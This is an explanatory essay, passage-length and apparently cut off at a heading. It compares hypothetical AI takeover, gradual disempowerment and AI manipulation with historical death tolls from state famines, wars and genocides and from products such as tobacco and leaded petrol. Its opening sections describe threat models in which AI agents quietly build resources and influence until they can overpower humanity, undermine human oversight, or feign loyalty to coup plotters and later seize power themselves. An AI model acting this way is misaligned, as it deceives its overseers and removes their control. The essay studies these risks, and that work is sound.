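# AI Takeover and Manipulation Compared with the Harms of States and Firms

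## What is being compared and what “worse” can mean

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how its risks compare with the harms caused by states and firms. Some argue that advanced AI systems could take away humanity's control of its own affairs, or steer what people believe and choose, and that this would be worse than anything a state or firm has done. Others answer that states and firms remain the greater danger, with or without AI. States and firms both count as institutions, as do the chartered companies that once governed territory, such as the English East India Company.

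China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is an example of harm by a state. The government kept taking grain from villages based on inflated harvest reports, and tens of millions of people died. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical harm from AI. In its scenario, machines have taken over most human work and the economy looks rich, but AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and prices rise until people struggle to afford necessities, even if no one wants that result.

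People go hungry in both cases, but on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the cases differ in whether the state or economy depends on those people. The Chinese state needed its peasants, and by 1962 it had cut its grain quotas and let households farm private plots again. An economy that could do without human labour would face no such pressure to change course.

### AI takeover, gradual disempowerment and human takeover

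AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, suddenly or in stages. The usual account starts with misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people they should serve. Such systems might prefer a world that they fully control, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and might be able to outsmart anyone who tried to stop them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond, describes a sudden takeover in which AI agents research new weapons, build up resources and influence, and act only once they are confident they can overpower humanity.

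In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them, without any AI system having to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered once they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero, from absolute disempowerment, in which people go hungry.

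Takeover can be distinguished from disempowerment by whether the AI systems act to gain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, similarly distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. Much of the literature, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), instead contrasts takeover with disempowerment by speed, which is a poor dividing line because a misaligned system could also gain control slowly.

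In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting control of a state or of the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, treats heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order, and AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

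Human takeover can be classed as a harm of AI or as something rulers and companies do to people. Whichever category includes it will look more dangerous, so two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about which is worse. Human takeover can also turn into AI takeover. Forethought considers a case in which plotters stage a coup using AI systems that only appear loyal, and those systems later seize power for themselves.

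### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Takeover concerns who holds power. The other half of the comparison concerns influence over beliefs and choices, which propaganda ministries and advertisers have long exercised. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses “persuasion” for any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. It then distinguishes several kinds of influence, some of which count as persuasion and some of which don't.

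| Kind of influence | How it works | In the showroom |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers open reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh | The dealer hands over the service history and explains why the new gearbox matters |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or impairs the other person's reasoning | The dealer hears that the buyer has a new baby and dwells on crashes until the buyer is too frightened to compare prices |
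| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | The dealer winds back the odometer |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the other person's options | The dealer keeps the keys to the buyer's old car until the buyer signs |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear, without removing any | The order form has the extended warranty already ticked |

Under these definitions, manipulation is a harmful kind of persuasion, and deception is a kind of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are related but distinct. The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. A nudge such as a pre-ticked box works largely because people tend to keep the default, and Akbulut and colleagues list exploiting such biases as a method of manipulation. They also require deception to be deliberate, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in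 others. The wider definition is easier to apply to AI because it does not require deciding whether a machine can intend anything.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass someone's judgement, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and the change is bad for them. The European Union's AI Act leans towards outcomes, since it prohibits subliminal techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Any comparison with institutions is affected by which kind of harm is counted. For example, a manipulative advertising campaign that reaches a billion people but changes almost no one's mind does a lot of process harm but little outcome harm.

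### Five measures of “worse”

The most familiar measure is the number of deaths. For a famine or war, this often means excess deaths, those above the number expected without the event, because many victims die of hunger or disease and no official records the cause. For a product such as tobacco, it means attributable deaths, the share of deaths from a disease that would not have occurred without exposure to the product.

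A second measure is the share of humanity affected. Thirty million deaths were about 1% of the three billion people alive in 1960, and would be under 0.4% of the population now. The share can also include people who survive an event, which makes it much larger than the death toll suggests for some harms.

Survivors also suffer from hunger, injury, grief and fear. This suffering is hard to measure, and even with perfect numbers we would have to choose between comparing how much each person suffers and comparing the total. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two hells that differ in this way. In one, ten people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Each person in the small hell suffers one more day, out of about 18,000, but the large hell contains nearly a million times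 as much suffering. Parfit thought it very implausible that extra suffering stops mattering once the total is high enough, though he also accepted that spreading the same amount over more people would be better.

AI scenarios differ most from ordinary disasters in how much say people lose over the future. This loss comes in degrees, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) traces it across scales, starting with one person's control over their own life. The paper focuses on what people can no longer do, regardless of what AI systems can do, so people may lose control even if no machine gains it.

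Finally, harms differ in reversibility, meaning whether people can undo the damage. Lock-in occurs when the people living under a state of affairs can no longer reverse it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between control that would be extremely costly to regain and control that would be impossible to regain. It adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction and could range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), recovery is hardest when a system actively resists correction. For Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recovery does not require a return to the old order, only that people keep, or can restore, the capacity for a viable human future.

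These measures can rank the same two events in opposite ways. The Chinese famine killed tens of millions of people, so it is far worse by deaths than a permanent, painless form of relative disempowerment in which no one is killed and everyone on Earth is well fed, but no one can change the course of events again. The famine is also worse by the suffering of survivors. But it struck a country with about a fifth of the world's people and ended within a few years, so the disempowerment is worse by share of humanity affected, loss of say and reversibility. Two people may therefore disagree about which event is worse even if they agree about what happens in both.

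### Severity and expected harm

All five measures concern severity, which is how bad an outcome is if it happens. Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability, so a more severe outcome can have a lower expected harm. In an invented example, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected harm of eight million deaths, while a commercial practice certain to kill a million people a year for twenty years has an expected harm of twenty million. The event is 400 times as severe but has less than half the expected harm. If its probability were one in a hundred, its expected harm would be eighty million deaths and the ranking would flip. Much of the dispute over AI is therefore about probabilities, on which experts differ widely.

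Comparing the famine of 1959–61 with a possible AI catastrophe sets a past event against a future risk. To compare future risks, we need the probability that states will do something similar again as well as the probability of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying probability by severity also requires a number for severity, and there is no agreed unit for loss of say. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem when they express the danger as a gap between AI capability and human control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so they treat the formula as shorthand and give no probability of extinction.

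### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

Extinction raises a problem that the smaller cases do not. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. His view looks absurd if we only count deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 80 million would add about 1% to the toll.

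Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill less than a second. Survivors of the 99% war might rebuild and continue that history, whereas the 100% war would end it. Parfit expected people with quite different values to agree. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would count the happiness of everyone who would have lived. People who see little value in such sums would still count the science, art and progress towards a just world that later centuries would have brought. Matthew Rendall, writing on the ethics of extinction, quotes one estimate that the 100% war would be something like a million times worse.

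Parfit was right about what most people think, at least in Britain and the United States. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people there for *The psychology of existential risk*. According to The Psychologist magazine, 1,251 of them were members of the British public who took part in a test with five variations on Parfit's case. Respondents wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors. More of them found it uniquely bad when prompted to consider long-term consequences, or when extinction meant forgoing a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly attend to the immediate death and suffering. The surveys are evidence of how people judge extinction, not of how bad it is, so a philosopher on either side could accept them.

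The main objection to Parfit is that people who never exist cannot lose anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so the missing generations add nothing to the harm. Going from 99% of people killed to 100% then adds 80 million deaths, which is terrible but a much smaller harm than killing the first 99%.

Parfit replied with what he called the Non-Identity Problem. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy, so the choice may be worse for none of them, yet it seems wrong. Something beyond harm to particular people appears to matter. Parfit admitted that he had not found a principle that would explain this without absurd results in other cases, and philosophers still have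 not agreed on a theory.

For AI the objection matters most if the feared outcome is extinction. It would remove the larger part of the claimed badness, though eight billion deaths would still exceed every toll that any institution has caused. It has less force against disempowerment, where people go on living and have to bear the loss themselves. (A strict version would ask whether those same people would have existed otherwise.)

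### Records and scenarios

The harms of states and firms are largely on record. Censuses show population losses, archives hold orders and company memoranda, and epidemiologists can compare smokers with non-smokers. Field studies have examined propaganda and advertising. Some use natural experiments, in which chance differences, such as in radio reception, take the place of random assignment.

The AI scenarios mostly have no historical record, because no AI system has taken over anything on the scale of a state. The evidence consists of theoretical argument, analogy with earlier institutions and conquerors, experiments in which people talk with AI systems, observations of AI systems in use, and expert forecasts. Some of this evidence is solid for what it covers. But a path to extinction has many steps, from a first failure through its spread to the failure of every rescue attempt. Sienicki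 and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path, and that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities no one has yet demonstrated.

Human extinction would leave no one to record it, so its absence from the historical record is weak evidence that it cannot happen. The record is also limited because it covers only times when rulers and companies still needed people to work, pay taxes and fight.

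## Deaths caused by states

The largest death tolls of the twentieth century came from wars, famines and campaigns of killing that governments started or made worse. Death registration tends to break down during these events, so most of the tolls are estimates, and historians' estimates for the same famine can differ by tens of millions.

### Three ways of counting

One way to count the people killed by a state is to add up the deaths in its own records. Police forces and camp administrations reported executions, transports and prisoner deaths to their superiors, and some of these reports survive. The totals are often precise, but they leave out anyone whom officials killed without recording it.

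Researchers compile datasets of battle deaths by using official histories, news reports and aid organisations' records to estimate how many people were killed in the fighting in each conflict. Some datasets cover only soldiers, while others include civilians caught in combat. None of them covers people who die of hunger or disease because war has disrupted farming and health care, and in poor countries these deaths are often the majority. Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch, who built one such dataset, put battle deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2001 at about 145,000. Surveys suggested that the war had caused 2.5 million deaths in all.

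Most famine tolls are estimates of excess deaths, so they depend on the death rate that demographers treat as normal. In a hypothetical country of 600 million people, with a normal death rate of 12 per 1,000 and an observed rate of 25, the difference of 13 per 1,000 amounts to 7.8 million excess deaths in a year. If the normal rate was really 15, the same number of deaths would give a toll of 6 million. Over three such years, the choice of normal rate would change the toll by 5.4 million.

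Famines also reduce births, and some published totals count these lost births along with the deaths. *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015) estimates the two separately for Ukraine in 1932–34, at 3.9 million excess deaths and 0.6 million lost births. The combined figure of 4.5 million is a population loss and overstates the death toll.

### The Holocaust

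Nazi Germany and its allies and collaborators murdered six million Jews, nearly two out of every three in Europe, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Introduction to the Holocaust*. The museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* breaks down the deaths by place and method. About 2.7 million Jews were murdered at five killing centres, mainly by poison gas. German forces and their helpers killed about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres at more than 1,500 places in eastern Europe. Another 800,000 to 1 million died in ghettos and camps, and at least 250,000 elsewhere. These figures add up to 5.75 to 5.95 million, and some are minimums.

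Other historians have reached similar totals using other methods. Raul Hilberg, who worked largely from German reports, estimated 5.1 million deaths. A team under Wolfgang Benz compared prewar and postwar populations country by country and estimated between 5.3 and just over 6 million. This range is narrow for a crime of such size, mainly because so much paperwork survives. *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution* points out that no master list of victims exists. However, the transports to the killing centres are among the best recorded parts of the genocide. The Nazis burned corpses and files as they retreated, but there were too many to destroy them all.

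Nazi Germany and its allies also killed around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles, at least 250,000 Roma and at least 250,000 disabled people in institutions.

The Holocaust is the clearest case of intent, since the regime built killing centres to murder Jews. The regime also killed disabled patients. Hitler halted the gassing of these patients in August 1941 after protests by German churchmen, but doctors went on killing them by starvation and injection. The murder of the Jews ended only when Allied armies overran the territory where it was taking place.

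### Famine and terror in the Soviet Union

*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) gives a range of estimates for deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, from 5 to 10.8 million. The historian Robert Conquest's figure of 7 million is cited most often, while the economic historians Davies and Wheatcroft estimate 5.5 to 6.5 million.

Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses* that the famine caused 3.9 million excess deaths in Ukraine and 3.3 million in Russia, excluding Kazakhstan. Relative to population, Ukraine's loss was about four times Russia's. The researchers reconstructed each region's population year by year between the 1926 and 1939 censuses, correcting for unregistered deaths, and counted as excess the deaths above a straight line drawn between the death rates of 1931 and 1935. At a press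 conference reported in Ukrinform's *Holodomor killed 3 million Ukrainians in half a year*, Levchuk put the toll for the whole Soviet Union at 8.7 million and said that 3 million of Ukraine's deaths occurred between January and July 1933.

The state was taking grain to feed the cities, to export and to store. Markevich and colleagues calculate that Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons in 1932 and that the state took 4.2 million of them. This left each rural person with about 0.5 kilograms of grain a day, but they needed about 0.78. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that starving peasants could not leave to look for food.

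Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant the Soviet famine to kill Ukrainians in particular. No one has found an order to that effect, and some scholars explain Ukraine's losses by bad weather and its importance as a grain region. Markevich and colleagues tested this with provincial data. Among provinces with equal harvests, those with more ethnic Ukrainians gave up more grain and lost more people, and the pattern in deaths also held outside Ukraine. They estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

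Those results are strong evidence that policy was biased against Ukrainians, though they don't prove a plan to exterminate them. It is less clear how the bias led to deaths. Levchuk and colleagues found the worst Ukrainian losses around Kyiv and Kharkiv, outside the main grain belt, and suspect that repression mattered more there than grain quotas. Markevich and colleagues attribute only about half of the bias in deaths to the quotas.

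Soviet death rates were back to normal in 1934. The government survived and kept its collective farms, but it had lost a lot of labour. Markevich and colleagues see signs in the records that it used more tractors to compensate.

The best evidence on Stalin's political terror comes from the Soviet archives. Conquest, writing in 1968 without access to Soviet files, estimated about a million executions in 1937–38. After the archives opened, J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and Viktor Zemskov published the police's own figure of 681,692 executions, along with just over a million deaths in the Gulag's labour camps from 1934 to 1953. Michael Ellman allowed for deaths missing from these incomplete files and put the toll of repression in 1937–38 alone at 950,000 to 1.2 million. Stalin called off the mass arrests in November 1938 and later had his police chief shot. Large-scale releases from the camps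 began within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953.

### The Great Leap Forward famine

China's famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise in a few years at the expense of the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the death toll for 1959–61 of 16.5 million by Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by Frank Dikötter. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011), a review of Dikötter's book, reports that specialist demographers' estimates mostly fall between 18 and 32.5 million.

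The highest of these three figures depends heavily on the assumed normal death rate. Dikötter started from the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million and scaled it up because party archives gave higher numbers than local gazetteers. But the archives do not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, and Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 per 1,000. Ó Gráda thinks this is implausibly low, because the rate just after the revolution was probably about 25, and cutting it to 10 in under a decade would have saved more than thirty million lives. *Tombstone*, an essay on the famine in the London Review of Books, describes Dikötter's figure as ten million above most experts' estimates but not preposterous.

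China had enough food to prevent mass starvation. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much grain as it needed to avoid high mortality. But planners set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and could not easily change it. When the harvest failed, output fell furthest in the most productive regions, which still had to deliver the largest share, so more people starved there than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of the deaths to this rigidity. The Great Leap Forward's other policies and the weather could account for the rest.

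Violence and false reports made the famine worse. In one year the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons when farmers had produced about 200 million, according to EBSCO's summary. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* recounts that party officials beat people to death on suspicion of hoarding. Dikötter estimates at least 2.5 million such deaths, which Ó Gráda considers a weakly supported guess.

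How much Mao knew is still in dispute, and Ó Gráda notes in the Dublin Review of Books' *Leaping into Darkness* (2014) that the main historians of the famine disagree about when he found out. Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, lost his post for criticising the Leap in July 1959, which probably discouraged others from reporting bad news. Ó Gráda thinks the leaders grasped the scale of the famine only late. Reports from Xinyang prefecture visibly shook Mao in October 1960, and the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, turned against the Leap after seeing his home village. The government then moved workers from industry back to farming and made concessions to the peasants, but millions had already died. Ó Gráda considers this culpable ignorance rather than deliberate starvation.

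### Bengal in 1943

Most estimates of the death toll from the Bengal famine of 1943, which happened under British rule, range from two to three million. In 1945, the official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths by comparing registered deaths with those of earlier years. Amartya Sen argued that the toll was nearly 3 million, because registration was poor and epidemics kept the death rate high long after the worst hunger had passed. Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated 2.1 million.

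Meng and colleagues report that Sen attributed the Bengal famine partly to rural labourers being unable to afford food from regions that had a surplus. War had pushed up prices. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, and British officials had removed boats and rice from the coast to keep them from an invader. The government in London turned down repeated requests for ships to carry grain. Historians dispute how short the harvest was, but few think officials planned to kill Bengalis. Indifference is a more accurate description, since the authorities put the war effort ahead of feeding the countryside.

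Wartime censorship suppressed news of the Bengal famine until August 1943, when *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of people dying in the streets. A new viceroy brought in the army to distribute food that autumn, and a good rice crop followed in December. Disease continued to kill people through 1944.

### The two world wars

The Correlates of War project, a standard source for battle deaths, lists about 8.6 million for the First World War and 16.6 million for the Second. Estimates that add civilians and prisoners usually range from 15 to 20 million for the First and 50 to 80 million for the Second. Estimates of Soviet losses in the Second World War depend heavily on method. Grigori Krivosheev counted 8.7 million military deaths from army records, while the demographers Andreev, Darskii and Kharkova compared populations before and after the war and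 found 26.6 million excess deaths of all kinds. China's wartime losses are far less certain and account for much of the range in estimates of the war's total deaths.

Governments chose to fight both world wars, but many of the deaths came from siege, hunger and disease that no one had specifically ordered. In the First World War, some soldiers and sailors helped stop the fighting by refusing to continue. The Petrograd garrison joined the crowds against the Tsar in early 1917, and German sailors mutinied in the autumn of 1918 when their admirals planned a last battle. The Second World War ended with the defeat of Germany and Japan.

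### Rummel's total for the century

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel tried to add up all killing by governments in the twentieth century, which he called democide. The term covers the intentional killing of unarmed people and deaths from reckless disregard for life, as in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not soldiers killed in battle. His web page *20th Century Democide* gives a total of 262 million, six times his figure for combat deaths.

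That total was once 174 million. Rummel later added 50 million for colonial rule and 38 million for Mao's famine, which he had previously counted as zero. According to Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, he added the famine deaths because he had concluded that government policy caused them intentionally. The addition did not reflect newly discovered deaths. Anyone who shares Ó Gráda's view of the famine would exclude most of the 38 million.

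Harff also objects that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked the Yugoslav figures against demographic research and found them much too high, because many came from hearsay and heavily biased writers. Dulić also rejects Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. The arithmetic supports Dulić where sources differ widely, because estimates cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. If one source gives 50,000 and a rumour gives a million, the midpoint is 525,000, more than ten times the lower figure.

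Harff nevertheless defends Rummel's attempt. Few perpetrators count their victims, colonial governments often kept no death records, and Rummel did publish the range of estimates behind each figure. His broad finding would also hold even if his total were far too high, since half of 262 million is still about three times his count of the century's combat deaths. The exact total is much less reliable, because a change of mind about intent could move it by 38 million.

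Rummel blamed mass killing by states on concentrated power and thought democracy was the cure. Harff thinks power makes mass killing possible but does not explain it. Saudi Arabia is highly authoritarian and executes hundreds of people, while squads authorised by Sri Lanka's democratic government killed between 13,000 and 30,000 in 1989–90. Harff attributes the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology.

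### Shares of the world's population

World population more than doubled between 1850 and 1960, so the same death toll was a smaller share of humanity in 1960 than in 1850. The table uses rounded world populations and includes the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864. Ó Gráda mentions, with some caution, the usual estimate of 20 million deaths in that war, mostly from famine and disease.

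| Event | Deaths (millions) | World population (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion | 20 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| First World War | 15–20 | 1.8 | 0.8–1.1% |
| Soviet famine | 5–10.8 | 2.1 | 0.2–0.5% |
| Second World War, including the Holocaust | 50–80 | 2.3 | 2.2–3.5% |
| Holocaust alone | 5.1–6 | 2.3 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Bengal famine | 1.5–3 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| Great Leap Forward famine | 16.5–45 | 3.0 | 0.6–1.5% |

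None of these events killed as much as 4% of humanity. The share of a single country or people killed can be far higher. Nazi Germany, for example, murdered most of Europe's Jews. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 until Vietnam invaded and overthrew them in 1979. Harff's revised estimate is that 1.2 to 1.3 million people died under their rule, out of a population of about 7 million, or more than one in six.

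### Nuclear arsenals

States created the danger of nuclear weapons and have so far survived it. In the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. In a 2022 modelling study, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. The estimate depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which modellers disagree about. But even a much smaller toll could exceed every figure in the table.

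On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped small signalling charges on the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on the submarine, helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave any such order, and accounts differ on whether he could have fired without permission from Moscow.

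The second alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. People disagree about how close the malfunction brought the world to war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Russian officials have since said that a launch would have required confirmation from other systems, such as ground radar. His defenders reply that reporting the attack as real at such a tense moment might have frightened the leadership into acting too soon.

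The absence of nuclear war so far is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding it throughout would have been only 2%, so a risk that high looks unlikely. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The 77 years without nuclear war are therefore little help in judging whether the annual risk is nearer 1% or 0.1%.

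### Endings and the upper limit

Foreign armies ended the killing by Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. The Soviet and Chinese governments stayed in power and changed their policies, partly because they needed harvests and people to bring them in. Bengal got famine relief after a newspaper defied the censors, and mutinies hastened the end of the First World War. In each case the rulers depended on people they could not fully control, or faced an enemy strong enough to defeat them. These checks tended to work late, after most of the victims of the Holocaust and the Chinese famine had died.

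Past death tolls are a poor guide to how many people a state could kill. In 1938, the deadliest wars on record had estimated tolls of around 20 million. The Second World War killed at least twice as many, and within a few years of its end two states had nuclear weapons. Also, no government has ever ruled the whole world, so every regime that carried out these killings faced other states that might one day defeat it.

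## Deaths and injuries caused by firms

Firms have seldom set out to kill people. Most deaths linked to them come from products that customers bought legally and that caused disease years later. No archive or census lists these victims, so epidemiologists estimate the number of deaths by comparing death rates in people who were and were not exposed to the products.

### How attributable deaths work

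To estimate attributable deaths, researchers need the share of the population exposed (p) and the relative risk (RR). The relative risk is the death rate from a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. The share of the disease's deaths attributable to the exposure is then:

p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Suppose a quarter of a country's adults smoke, so p = 0.25, and smokers die of a certain disease at three times the rate of non-smokers, so RR = 3. Then p(RR − 1) is 0.5, and dividing 0.5 by 1 + 0.5 gives one third. If the disease kills 900,000 people, 300,000 of the deaths are attributable to smoking. To see why, set the non-smokers' death rate at 1. With a quarter of adults at 3 and the rest at 1, the average is 1.5. If nobody smoked, it would fall to 1, a drop of one third.

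The formula assumes that the exposure causes the whole difference in risk. If smokers also drink more, alcohol may explain some of their extra deaths, and researchers have to adjust for it. The formula also can't identify which deaths are among the 300,000 caused by smoking. The shares of deaths attributed to different exposures can add up to more than 100%, because some deaths count under more than one exposure. For example, someone who died of a heart attack might have lived if they had never smoked, or if they had breathed cleaner air.

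The largest project of this kind is the Global Burden of Disease study, led from the University of Washington. Its 2021 edition, *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, covers 631 pairings of a risk factor with a health outcome and compares people's actual exposure with the level that would carry the least risk.

### Tobacco

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the project's results for its own figures. WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) puts tobacco deaths at more than seven million a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. For smoking alone, *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Smoking-Related Diseases* estimates 6.2 million deaths in 2021 (range 5.0 to 7.2 million), about 9% of all deaths in the world.

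Estimates of tobacco deaths are among the most reliable for any product, because the relative risks are large and researchers have found them in many countries. Richard Doll and colleagues followed more than 34,000 male British doctors for fifty years from 1951 and found that lifelong cigarette smokers died about ten years younger than non-smokers. The usual estimate is that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, which exceeds even the high estimates of deaths in the Second World War.

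### Leaded petrol

Oil companies added lead to petrol from 1923 to stop engines knocking. Petrol was the main source of lead in Americans' blood from the 1940s until the late 1980s, according to *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). McFarland and colleagues estimate that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier lead levels from petrol consumption. Their estimates also include the effects of lead from paint and pipes.

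Lead also damages the heart and arteries, but estimates of the resulting deaths have moved a great deal in a few years:

| Estimate | Year covered | Deaths from lead of all kinds (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease 2021 | 2021 | 1.5 |
| Global Burden of Disease 2023 | 2023 | 3.5 |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | 2019 | 5.5 |

The lowest estimate of deaths from lead exposure comes from *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure*. Its range runs from below zero to 3.1 million, so its data are compatible with no deaths at all. WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) gives 3.5 million. The highest estimate, by two World Bank economists, has a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million, according to MDedge's *Lead Exposure Still Global Health Burden*. Earlier work had counted only the harm that lead does by raising blood pressure, while the economists included other damage such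 as hardened arteries. Roy Harrison, an air pollution expert quoted in TRT World's *Lead poisoning causes over five million deaths a year*, objected that they had applied a relationship found in an American survey to the whole world.

NASCAR, the American stock car series, used leaded fuel until 2007, long after ordinary drivers had stopped. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) used this as a natural experiment, comparing places with and without races, and found that leaded racing fuel raised deaths among elderly people. According to The Hill, they estimated that removing the lead prevented 91 deaths per 100,000 people in counties with racetracks.

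The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* uses the racetrack results to check the highest estimate. That estimate implies a relative risk of about 1.5 at the average blood lead level in poorer countries, and the racetrack data imply about 2. The check supports a toll in the millions only weakly, because it requires guessing how a small change in the share of children with high readings translates into average blood lead, then extending the result fifty-fold. The paper found only two studies of this kind on adult deaths, compared with eleven on children's test scores.

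None of the three totals separates leaded petrol from other sources of lead. The 2023 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, attributes the heart disease largely to lead that built up in people's bones before countries removed it from petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme often cites an estimate that the phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. A toll of one to three million deaths a year from leaded petrol therefore seems plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for tobacco.

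### Prescription opioids and asbestos

In the United States, nearly 280,000 people died between 1999 and 2021 of overdoses involving prescription opioids, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC counted these deaths from death certificates, so the figure does not depend on an estimate of relative risk. But it includes people who bought pills on the street or had also taken heroin or fentanyl, and it omits people who started on pills and later died of heroin alone.

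Abby Alpert and colleagues (2022) tested how much Purdue Pharma's marketing of the painkiller OxyContin contributed to overdose deaths. When Purdue launched the drug in 1996, five states made doctors write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms and send a copy to a state agency. Purdue expected doctors in those states to resist and marketed the drug less there. Overdose deaths grew much more slowly in the five states than elsewhere, even after they dropped the forms. This is good evidence that Purdue's marketing caused many deaths, including later ones from heroin and fentanyl.

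Workplace exposure to asbestos is usually estimated to kill more than 200,000 people a year. Many others live with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that leaves them short of breath. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, can be attributed to asbestos fairly confidently because it is rare in people who were never exposed. Lung cancer is harder to attribute because many asbestos workers also smoked.

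### Four products together

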